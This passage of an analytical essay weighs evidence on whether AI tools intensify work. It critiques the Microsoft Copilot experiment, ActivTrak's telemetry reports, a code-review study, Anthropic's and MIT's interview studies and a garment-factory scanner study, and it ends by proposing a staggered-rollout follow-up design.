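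| Hours per week | Average before | Effect among everyone given access | Effect among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sessions | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email sessions outside the usual working day | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Concentration time | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Scheduled Teams video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Word sessions | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

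The two effects on email come from the same data. The smaller one, 1.3 hours, is the average effect of receiving a license, including for people who ignored theirs. The larger one, 3.6 hours, is an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a license. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average effect by the increase in regular use that resulted from the licenses. This method assumes that a license affected email only by turning people into regular users. Comparing these users directly with the control group would have reintroduced self-selection.

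The two figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points, or about 36 additional regular users for every 100 licenses. If each saved 3.56 hours, together they saved about 128 hours, or about 1.3 hours per license.

This method probably slightly overstates how much time regular users saved. Around 90 of every 100 people with a license tried Copilot at least once, and the calculation attributes any time the occasional users saved to the regular users. If 54 occasional users had each saved half an hour, the saving per regular user would drop from 3.6 hours to about 2.8.

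Time in meetings barely changed, although people used Copilot most in Teams. The 95% range for the effect of a license runs from about half a minute less to ten minutes more a week, so a meaningful reduction is very unlikely. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can reorganize her inbox on her own but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. She can arrive late or leave early without their agreement, and workers with licenses were slightly more likely to do so.

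The after-hours results weigh against Ranganathan and Ye's conclusion. Time spent on email outside the usual working day fell by 18 minutes a week among everyone given access and by 50 minutes among regular users. That is a somewhat bigger proportional drop than for email as a whole, so people were not simply moving their email from the afternoon to the evening.

But this measure covers only email. If a worker skipped her evening email and spent the time asking Copilot to draft a presentation, that would count as an improvement. The measure also fixes each person's working day as the eight hours in which they were most active during one month before the experiment. So the experiment is good evidence that an AI assistant can reduce after-hours email, but weak evidence about after-hours work in general.

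Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment limits how much that could influence the results, and the finding that Copilot did not change the length of meetings does little to promote the product.

### Why the logs show no task expansion

Dillon and colleagues conclude that people with Copilot kept doing the same kind of work and did not add to their responsibilities. They infer this mainly from Word, where total time did not rise significantly and the number of documents people completed as main editor rose by about 4%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the earlier report, workers with licenses became main editor of 5% more Word documents, which Dillon and colleagues considered statistically significant. The two estimates are nearly the same size, but the later analysis calculated the uncertainty more cautiously and included only regular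 Word users. "No sign of new responsibilities" is a fair summary, though the effect they were looking for was small.

A larger problem is that the researchers could not see what anyone was working on. To protect privacy, Microsoft gave them no content from emails or documents, and they had no records from programs outside Microsoft's office software. If a designer had used the hours she saved on email to start writing code, the log would have shown less time in Outlook and more concentration time, the same pattern the researchers found. Regular users gained almost four hours of concentration time a week, but the experiment provides no evidence of how they spent it.

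There may also have been less task expansion among Copilot users, because Copilot in 2023 and 2024 mostly summarized emails and meetings and drafted text. At the company Ye studied, people used AI to write code and ran several agents at once. An agent that writes working software can let a project manager do part of someone else's job, whereas getting through email faster does not.

The typical participant in the experiment had only one close coworker who also had a license for the tool. Ranganathan and Ye's cycle depends on people getting used to each other's speed, which can hardly happen when only one person in a team has the tool. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between workers with more and fewer licensed coworkers. But even in the half with more, an average of only 37% of coworkers had licenses, so the researchers caution that they may have been unable to detect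 an effect on teams.

The design would have made the cycle hard to detect anyway, because the researchers compared people with and without licenses at the same firm. If faster colleagues had raised expectations for everyone, both groups would have felt the pressure, and the difference between them would not have shown it.

Firm size probably matters too. Microsoft invited only very large, mostly multinational firms, where a designer may need permission to open the code, whereas in a company of 200 she can ask an engineer directly. This is a guess, since neither study compared firms of different sizes.

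Ye's observations therefore do not contradict the experiment. Copilot saved people time on email, while the employees Ye watched had better tools, more colleagues using them and more freedom to try other people's work. The experiment does count against the broad claim in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* that the "natural tendency" of AI-assisted work is intensification, because at least one kind of work, email, shrank in the 66 firms studied.

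### ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison

ActivTrak's analyses seem to support Ranganathan and Ye more directly. In March 2026 the company published a report on 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations. For a smaller group of 10,584 people, it compared activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent in every measured category of work rose, by 27% to 346%, including 104% for email, 145% for chat and messaging, and 94% for business management tools. ActivTrak calls the data "unambiguous" evidence that AI does not reduce workloads.

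These increases are hard to fit into a day. Across all employees in the report, productive time averaged 6 hours 36 minutes in 2025, up 19 minutes from 2023, while the workday span shrank from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. If the measured categories cover all productive work, an AI adopter who started from the 2023 average of 6 hours 17 minutes would reach almost eight hours with a 27% increase, the smallest reported. That would leave 45 minutes for everything else. A 104% increase would bring her to 12 hours 49 minutes, about four hours longer than the workday. Without extending the workday, she could increase her productive time by at most 39%, even if she worked through every break.

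Those averages describe all employees, and ActivTrak does not report how long the 10,584 adopters worked. Their days probably did not grow enormously. The categories may cover only a small part of the day. If 20 minutes of email, 10 of chat and 15 of business management grew at the reported rates, they would add about 50 minutes, and work that ActivTrak did not categorize could have shrunk to make room.

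ActivTrak does not explain how it averaged the changes, which could also affect the result. If one employee goes from 2 minutes of chat a day to 8 (up 300%) and another goes from 60 minutes to 57 (down 5%), the average of the two percentages is an increase of 148%, but their combined chat time rises only 5%, from 62 minutes to 65.

The report's figures can't all be changes in the same people's total minutes under its definitions. It defines collaboration as time in meeting software plus chat and messaging, and gives its increase after AI adoption as 5%, which is below the supposed minimum increase of 27%. If chat rose by 145% while the total rose by only 5%, time in meetings must have fallen unless chat was a tiny part of the total, yet the report lists no category that fell.

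Gaps in the records could make every category appear to rise. If ActivTrak added up minutes over each 180-day period, a new employee who joined 90 days before trying AI would appear to double her time on every kind of work. Daily averages would avoid this, but the report does not specify whether ActivTrak used totals or averages.

Burleigh's *Fortune* article, *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (2026), gives a different answer, that people made room by giving up focused work. This explanation works only if the added work took little time. According to *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak's press release for the report, AI users lost 23 minutes of focused time a day, less than half of the 50 minutes in the example above. The declines Burleigh cites, 9% in the length of focused sessions and 2% in focused hours, are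 for all employees over three years, not for people who had just adopted AI.

Even if the minutes were recorded perfectly, the comparison would not show that AI caused the change. The 180 days before adoption may include a quiet summer, and the 180 days after it a busy autumn. ActivTrak also reports that collaboration rose by 34% among all employees between 2023 and 2025, so some of the increase among adopters might have happened anyway. The report gives no comparison with people who did not adopt AI for its work categories.

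### Ninety minutes

In October 2026 ActivTrak published a second analysis, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which compared 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September. Non-users averaged a workday span of 7.6 hours, while the averages for groups of AI users ranged from 8.4 to 9.1 hours, according to Sugue's *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (2026). The gap was therefore 48 minutes for the group of AI users with the shortest average span and 90 minutes for the group with the longest.

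Self-selection could explain the whole gap, a possibility Tech Times UK also raised. Some self-selection is almost inevitable among the heaviest users, because they had to use AI for more than 45 minutes and in at least five sessions a day to qualify, which someone who works three hours a day would struggle to do.

The after-hours figures also raise doubts about a simple link between more AI use and longer days. Heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work a day than non-users. Tech Times UK reports that work outside scheduled hours made up 32.3% of the workday for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users. If those percentages refer to the workday span, a non-user with a span of 7.6 hours did about 2.4 hours of after-hours work. A heavy user did about 2.7 hours, which implies a span of about 8.4 hours. That would put heavy users near the bottom of the range for AI users, and the 90-minute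 gap would apply to people who used AI less.

Non-users did nearly a third of their work outside scheduled hours, which is also odd. The schedules in the software probably often differ from the hours people work.

ActivTrak's other publications give quite different gaps. ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer. ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026), published in July, gave AI users 17 more productive minutes a day than non-users. It put the average span at 7 hours 5 minutes for people who delegated tasks to AI and 6 hours 46 minutes for those who had built it into their workflows. Both spans are shorter than the one the October analysis gives for people who used no AI, although the two analyses overlap from April to June. ActivTrak warns readers not to compare its figures across reports because its definitions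 differ, so nobody outside the company can tell whether AI users' days are getting longer.

The October figures on multitasking show another limit of logs. Heavy users switched between applications 1.1 times an hour and non-users 0.95 times, or roughly one extra switch a day. People whose AI was built into their main application, as it often was for software engineers, switched only 0.6 times an hour. That lower rate does not necessarily mean they were less distracted than people without AI, because an engineer can run three agents in one coding program without leaving it. Ranganathan and Ye describe this kind of juggling, which a count of application switches would not capture.

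### Logs of code

Researchers can draw stronger conclusions when the log records what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. It used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target after ten months.

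Developers who adopted AI early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than others. Comparing users with non-users, as ActivTrak did in October, would have made that whole gap look like an effect of AI.

Unlike Ye's company, this one had a target, but its log confirms on a large scale one thing she saw: each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Output grew most, proportionally, among managers, which would fit task expansion, though a manager who goes from one pull request a month to three has tripled her output without doing much coding. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the overall gain. The researchers saw only formal reviews, so their data would not include a quick explanation at someone's desk.

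Even with code, researchers have to choose a measure of productivity. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combined developers' logs with a survey and interviews, used the number of characters typed. That number grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. In the survey, 56.5% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent coding. Both results can be true, because people may type more in less time. The extra typing could also come from fixing code that the AI got wrong.

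### One prompt before lunch

In an invented example, a product manager asks an AI agent at 12:29 to build a feature that lets customers download a report. She goes to lunch at 12:30 and returns at 1:15 to check the result. Ranganathan and Ye report that some employees did much the same.

| Method | What the researcher would learn | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The product manager typed for a minute, remarked that the agent could work while she ate, and left | Whether she thought about the feature over lunch, and what she did on days without a visit |
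| Interview some months later | She often sends a "quick last prompt", and lunch no longer feels like much of a break | How often she does it, and how restful her lunches used to be |
| Questionnaire the next day | She did not use AI during lunch | The prompt, because she sent it before lunch |
| Activity log | She sent a prompt at 12:29 and did not touch the keyboard again until 1:15 | Why she sent it, whose job it was, and what she did in between |

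A researcher who had only one of these records could easily misjudge the event, though none of them is false. Lunch looks like a proper break in the questionnaire, but how it appears in the log depends on the rules for classifying activity. Her workday span is the same whether she rests for 45 minutes or discusses the feature with a colleague over a sandwich, so a measure of span cannot detect the lost breaks that Ranganathan and Ye describe. If the software counts the agent's activity as hers, the log will show her working through lunch. The definition of concentration time in the Copilot experiment would also count her lunch as time spent concentrating.

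The log is much better for counting, because Ye could watch only a few people at a time. The log could show how many of the 200 employees sent a prompt just before a long gap in activity on every working day, and whether more did so in November than in May. If the records went back far enough, they could also show whether lunch breaks had become shorter since the tools arrived.

Counting prompts would not show whether a product manager's prompt added to anybody's work. If an engineer later spent twenty minutes at the product manager's desk explaining what went wrong, that time would look like a break in the telemetry from the engineer's computer, but Ye could watch the conversation and ask them both about it.

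## How far do findings from one firm apply, and how could they be tested?

Ranganathan and Ye studied one company, so they cannot tell how many others are like it. More visits or interviews there, or even a perfect measure of every employee's workload, would not have helped. Use varied so widely across firms in the Copilot experiment that a researcher who had visited only the firm with the heaviest or lightest use would have formed a very misleading picture of the rest.

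One case can still support a conclusion about how something happens, though not about how common it is. The methodologist Robert Yin calls this analytic generalization, in contrast to the statistical generalization that a representative survey allows. If Ranganathan and Ye have correctly described how AI added to work at this company, the same thing should happen wherever the same conditions hold. They go further when they call intensification the "natural tendency" of AI-assisted work, because they specify no conditions.

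### What the mechanism probably needs

The examples in the magazine article suggest at least four conditions, though this list is an inference and not the researchers' own.

Much of the extra work was software work. AI writes code well, people can try an idea in minutes and throw it away, and there is nearly always another feature worth building. Employees also had broad access to AI. If subscriptions had been limited to engineers, the designers could not have started coding.

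Job boundaries at the firm were loose enough for a product manager to submit code, whereas a pharmacy assistant is not allowed to prescribe drugs, even if she has learned a lot from a chatbot. Colleagues at the firm could also see each other's work. The self-reinforcing cycle depends on this, because expectations rise when people notice how fast others are. A freelance translator working alone at home would not see this, although she might infer it if her clients shortened their deadlines.

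Some findings depend on fewer conditions than others. Prompting a chatbot over lunch takes only one person with an unfinished task, so it may be common even in workplaces where nobody's job has expanded.

The mechanism should fail where demand is fixed. Suppose a payroll clerk prepares 200 payslips a month in 40 hours, and AI halves the time each one takes. Her employer still needs only 200 payslips, so she gets 20 hours back unless she is given other work. If the employer merges her job with another clerk's, her work may well intensify, but only because of a manager's decision.

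Work can also intensify in a job with fixed tasks. A call center worker whose software connects the next caller as soon as she hangs up will take more calls if AI shortens each one. She does more work in the same hours without taking on new kinds of tasks or feeling any enthusiasm. A survey that found intensification in call centers would therefore not confirm Ranganathan and Ye's explanation.

### Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies

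Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers far more workplaces than the Berkeley Haas study, but in much less depth. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published it on 23 November after 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) explains that the researchers chose US enterprise customers to get a varied sample, not one that represents the economy. The sample included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers, and the interviews were anonymous.

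Anthropic's researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies, so at least 50 of the companies had only one. Unlike Ye, they could seldom compare colleagues' accounts, but they could learn whether something similar happened at a trucking company.

Task expansion also happened outside technology companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes a former airport operations manager who built vehicle-tracking software with AI. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, wrote a program to monitor filtration rates. Both examples still involve software. Besides job boundaries, cost also limited task expansion. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment board with AI but gave up after working out the costs.

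The interviewees also described AI users creating work for their colleagues. They called one version the "Claude grenade", in which a heavy user hands the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or emails the whole company with Claude's help. Readers spend many minutes working out what the sender wants from a message that took seconds to produce. Engineers at the company Ye studied were in a similar position when they had to finish other people's code.

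The interviews also support Ranganathan and Ye's report that employees absorbed work that might once have justified a new hire. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job. One company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves. This is also task expansion, and it could be expensive if the executives spend much time on it.

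The evidence on workload is mixed. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more rest. This fits the claim that AI rarely reduces work. But one executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Employees who hide free time from their boss may also hide it from a researcher, so the 1% is probably too low. These employees are the kind of exception missing from Ranganathan and Ye's article.

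Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered an earlier report, pointed out that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. Interviewing only customers also leaves out companies that tried Claude and dropped it. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census", which seems fair. The unflattering results, such as the grenades, are easier to trust because Anthropic had little reason to invent them.

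### MIT's study of large employers

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies for an MIT working group, concentrating on large employers in healthcare and life sciences; retail; manufacturing; and finance, insurance and real estate. They interviewed technical leaders developing AI applications, and managers and workers on teams that used them. More than 50 organizations took part in the group's interviews, meetings and events, presumably because they were already interested in AI. Armstrong and Shah describe the companies they studied as on the frontier, so the companies are no more typical than Anthropic's customers.

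These employers mostly used AI to speed up tedious, nearly routine tasks, to stand in for experts from several fields, and to help novices with unfamiliar work. Ranganathan and Ye saw something close to the third use when designers learned to code. In all three, workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service representatives now monitor a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves.

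Supervising work can be better or worse than doing it. Armstrong and Shah compare supervising AI with long-standing jobs overseeing machines. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid and intense work, while many people who oversee factory machines earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. AI could likewise leave one person with tedious checking and another with difficult problems to solve. The researchers also found that employees had considerable discretion over how they used the tools, and that companies deployed them in very different ways. If these findings hold, any "natural tendency" of AI-assisted work must be weak enough for managers to change.

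Armstrong and Shah asked whether AI can make jobs better, meaning better pay, prospects and safety and more engaging or flexible work. Their definition leaves out total workload. They warn that too heavy a workload could drive people out of otherwise good jobs, but a shift to supervising does not show whether anyone worked longer days.

Google's Digital Future Initiative and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the work. Google sells AI tools, and the conclusion that employers can choose to create good jobs with AI suits its business. Funding a university group gives a sponsor less control than employing the researchers, as Anthropic does.

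Both projects relied heavily on what people said about their work, so they share the weaknesses of Ye's interviews, and neither had a researcher in one office for eight months. Together they make it much more plausible that task expansion happens in many places. They add little about work during evenings and lunch breaks, which needs closer observation.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

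In August 2025, while Ye was in the field, Anthropic's researchers surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, held 53 in-depth interviews and analyzed records of how staff used the coding agent Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). With these methods they could count changes and help explain them, but their study did not include observation, as Ranganathan and Ye's did.

Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the employee's name. Researchers could use the name to match a person's answers to her usage records, which is the best way to find out whether people describe their own habits accurately. The drawback is that employees were telling their employer, by name, how much they used its main product.

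The survey had no real baseline either. Respondents estimated what share of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points, so an engineer who remembered 21% and one who remembered 39% would have given the same answer. Like Ye's interviews, the survey relied on memory, although everyone answered the same question about the same date.

In a later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed employees over time and found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But much else was changing at the fast-growing company, and more output does not necessarily mean more work.

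Other results from that study fit Ranganathan and Ye's description of multitasking. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people built tools to monitor the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* story, reports that employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. This time may have replaced other work, so these figures do not show that employees worked longer weeks.

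Anthropic is an extreme case because its employees build the tool they use. Its motives also matter. Outside researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the report's purpose and framing, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could soon go public.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that analyses by AI labs often answer "the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage and analyze the results, while it collected the data. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to study what time of day people send work prompts, but they would receive only aggregate figures, which could not show whether a particular person had stopped taking lunch breaks.

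### From the factory floor to the production records

In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson used full-cycle research, a method that would also suit the AI study. Investigators start with field observation, use it to form hypotheses, and test these with quantitative data. They may then return to the field with new questions from the results.

Their factory had put scanners at the workstations on three of its 12 production lines in late 2012. Each worker scanned a tag on every garment and immediately saw how many pieces she had done and how efficient she was. Managers had planned for supervisors to use the data to discipline slow workers, but the supervisors never did, and pay stayed the same.

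Workers on the lines with scanners nevertheless began competing with themselves. One described "slipping into a game without even realizing it". People who sewed pants mostly enjoyed this, because their work was simple and piece counts measured it fairly. People who sewed jackets took pride in quality and felt that the scanner reduced them to a number. The researchers therefore predicted that scanners would raise productivity on simple work and lower it on complex work.

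They tested the prediction with daily records from 2009 to 2014. Efficiency is the time the factory allows for a garment divided by the time a line takes to make it, so a line that takes 50 minutes on a garment allowed 30 minutes is 60% efficient.

| Production lines | Before scanners | After scanners | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants, with scanners (2 lines) | 64.2% | 73.0% | +8.8 |
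| Pants, without (7 lines) | 59.4% | 60.1% | +0.7 |
| Jackets, with scanners (1 line) | 68.8% | 63.9% | −4.9 |
| Jackets, without (2 lines) | 57.5% | 62.1% | +4.5 |

The changes come from unrounded figures. On the pants lines, the estimated effect of the scanners is 8.8 minus 0.7, or 8.1 points. On the jacket lines, it is −4.9 minus 4.5, or −9.4 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The lines without scanners show what would probably have happened without them, provided the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. Managers had chosen the lines nearest to the engineers who maintained the equipment, a choice unrelated to how productive the lines were.

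The average effect across all 12 lines was only 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the scanners did nothing. AI might also lengthen an engineer's day and shorten a payroll clerk's, and a company-wide average would then be a poor guide to either. Ranganathan said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* that the effects of such measurement were "not all bad or not all good". The claim that AI "consistently" intensified work leaves less room for such differences.

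Only one jacket line had scanners, so an unrelated problem there could have caused the whole decline. Ranganathan and Benson therefore also compared simple and complex operations within the pants lines. Efficiency rose by about 5 points on the simple operations and fell by about 4 on the complex ones, although the rise was less statistically certain. The researchers acknowledge that the production records could not show that workers were playing a game. They rely on the fieldwork for evidence of that mechanism and on the records for evidence of its effect on output.

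The research team arrived about a year and a half after the scanners, much as Ye arrived after the AI tools. The team could still reconstruct a baseline because the factory had counted its output by hand for years, whereas a technology company has no equally good record of effort.

The factory test has limits as a model because its data came from the same factory where the researchers had formed their hypotheses. It could confirm the pattern there but not show that it holds in other factories. The prediction was also not blind, because workers and managers had told the researchers in interviews whether they thought output had risen.

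The two projects produced very similar explanations. In both, people got immediate feedback and worked harder without being told to, often before they noticed they were doing it. People may commonly react this way to responsive technology. Ranganathan may also have been quicker to see the pattern the second time because she had already published a similar theory. A quantitative test at a new company would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

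### A possible follow-up

Ranganathan and Ye's explanation could be tested at a company of about 200 people that is about to introduce a new AI agent, although this design is not their own. A technology company without any AI would now be hard to find, so everyone would keep their existing tools. The test would therefore measure the added effect of the new agent, not the overall effect of AI since 2022.

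Suppose the company has 20 teams of ten. After two months of measurement, five randomly chosen teams get the agent, and another five get it every two months until everyone has it. The agent goes to whole teams because the cycle depends on colleagues seeing each other's work. As in the garment factory, the estimated effect would be the change in teams with the agent minus the change in teams still waiting for it.

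| Part of the follow-up | Claim it would test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered access | The agent causes the extra work | Work grows just as much in teams that are still waiting |
| Time diaries | Work spreads into breaks and evenings | People with the agent rest as often and as long as before |
| Workload before and after | People take on more work than the agent saves them | Total hours and effort fall, or people drop as much work as they add |
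| Repeat visits | Expectations rise, and the extra work outlasts the excitement | People go back to their old pace without being penalized |

The diaries could cover only three random days in each two-month period. Once an hour on those days, employees would note what they had done, whether they had used AI and whether the task used to be someone else's. Perlow's engineers grew tired of their logs, so asking employees for more would probably produce worse data. To measure workload, the researchers would record hours and effort separately and include time spent fixing colleagues' work.

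Ye or another fieldworker would visit before the rollout, during it, and again six and 12 months after the last team got the agent. They could ask why a designer had stopped coding or what happened to the engineer who refused more work. The visits could also help explain the figures, which might show that operations staff started working later but not why.

As in the Copilot experiment, pressure from faster colleagues could reach people without the tool, which would make the estimated effect too small. Researchers could ask people in the waiting teams when expectations rose and whose work prompted the rise. A similar company not introducing the agent would be a better comparison, if one agreed to take part.

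Twenty teams is also a small sample. If a team's average week normally varies by about two hours for unrelated reasons, the 95% range around the estimated effect would extend nearly two hours in either direction halfway through the rollout, when ten teams have the agent and ten don't. The researchers would probably detect an increase of three hours a week but not one of half an hour. They should write down their predictions before the first team gets the agent, so that they can't pick whichever of the many measures happened to rise.

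Even a clear result would come from only one more software company. To find out how widely the mechanism applies, the researchers should repeat the rollout in a workplace where they expect the mechanism to fail, such as a payroll office with a fixed number of payslips and little freedom to take on other work. If the clerks there went home earlier while the software teams stayed later, that would suggest the mechanism depends on loose job boundaries and endless demand. If the clerks' days became fuller too, though no manager had given them more to do, something other than those two conditions must be adding to the work.
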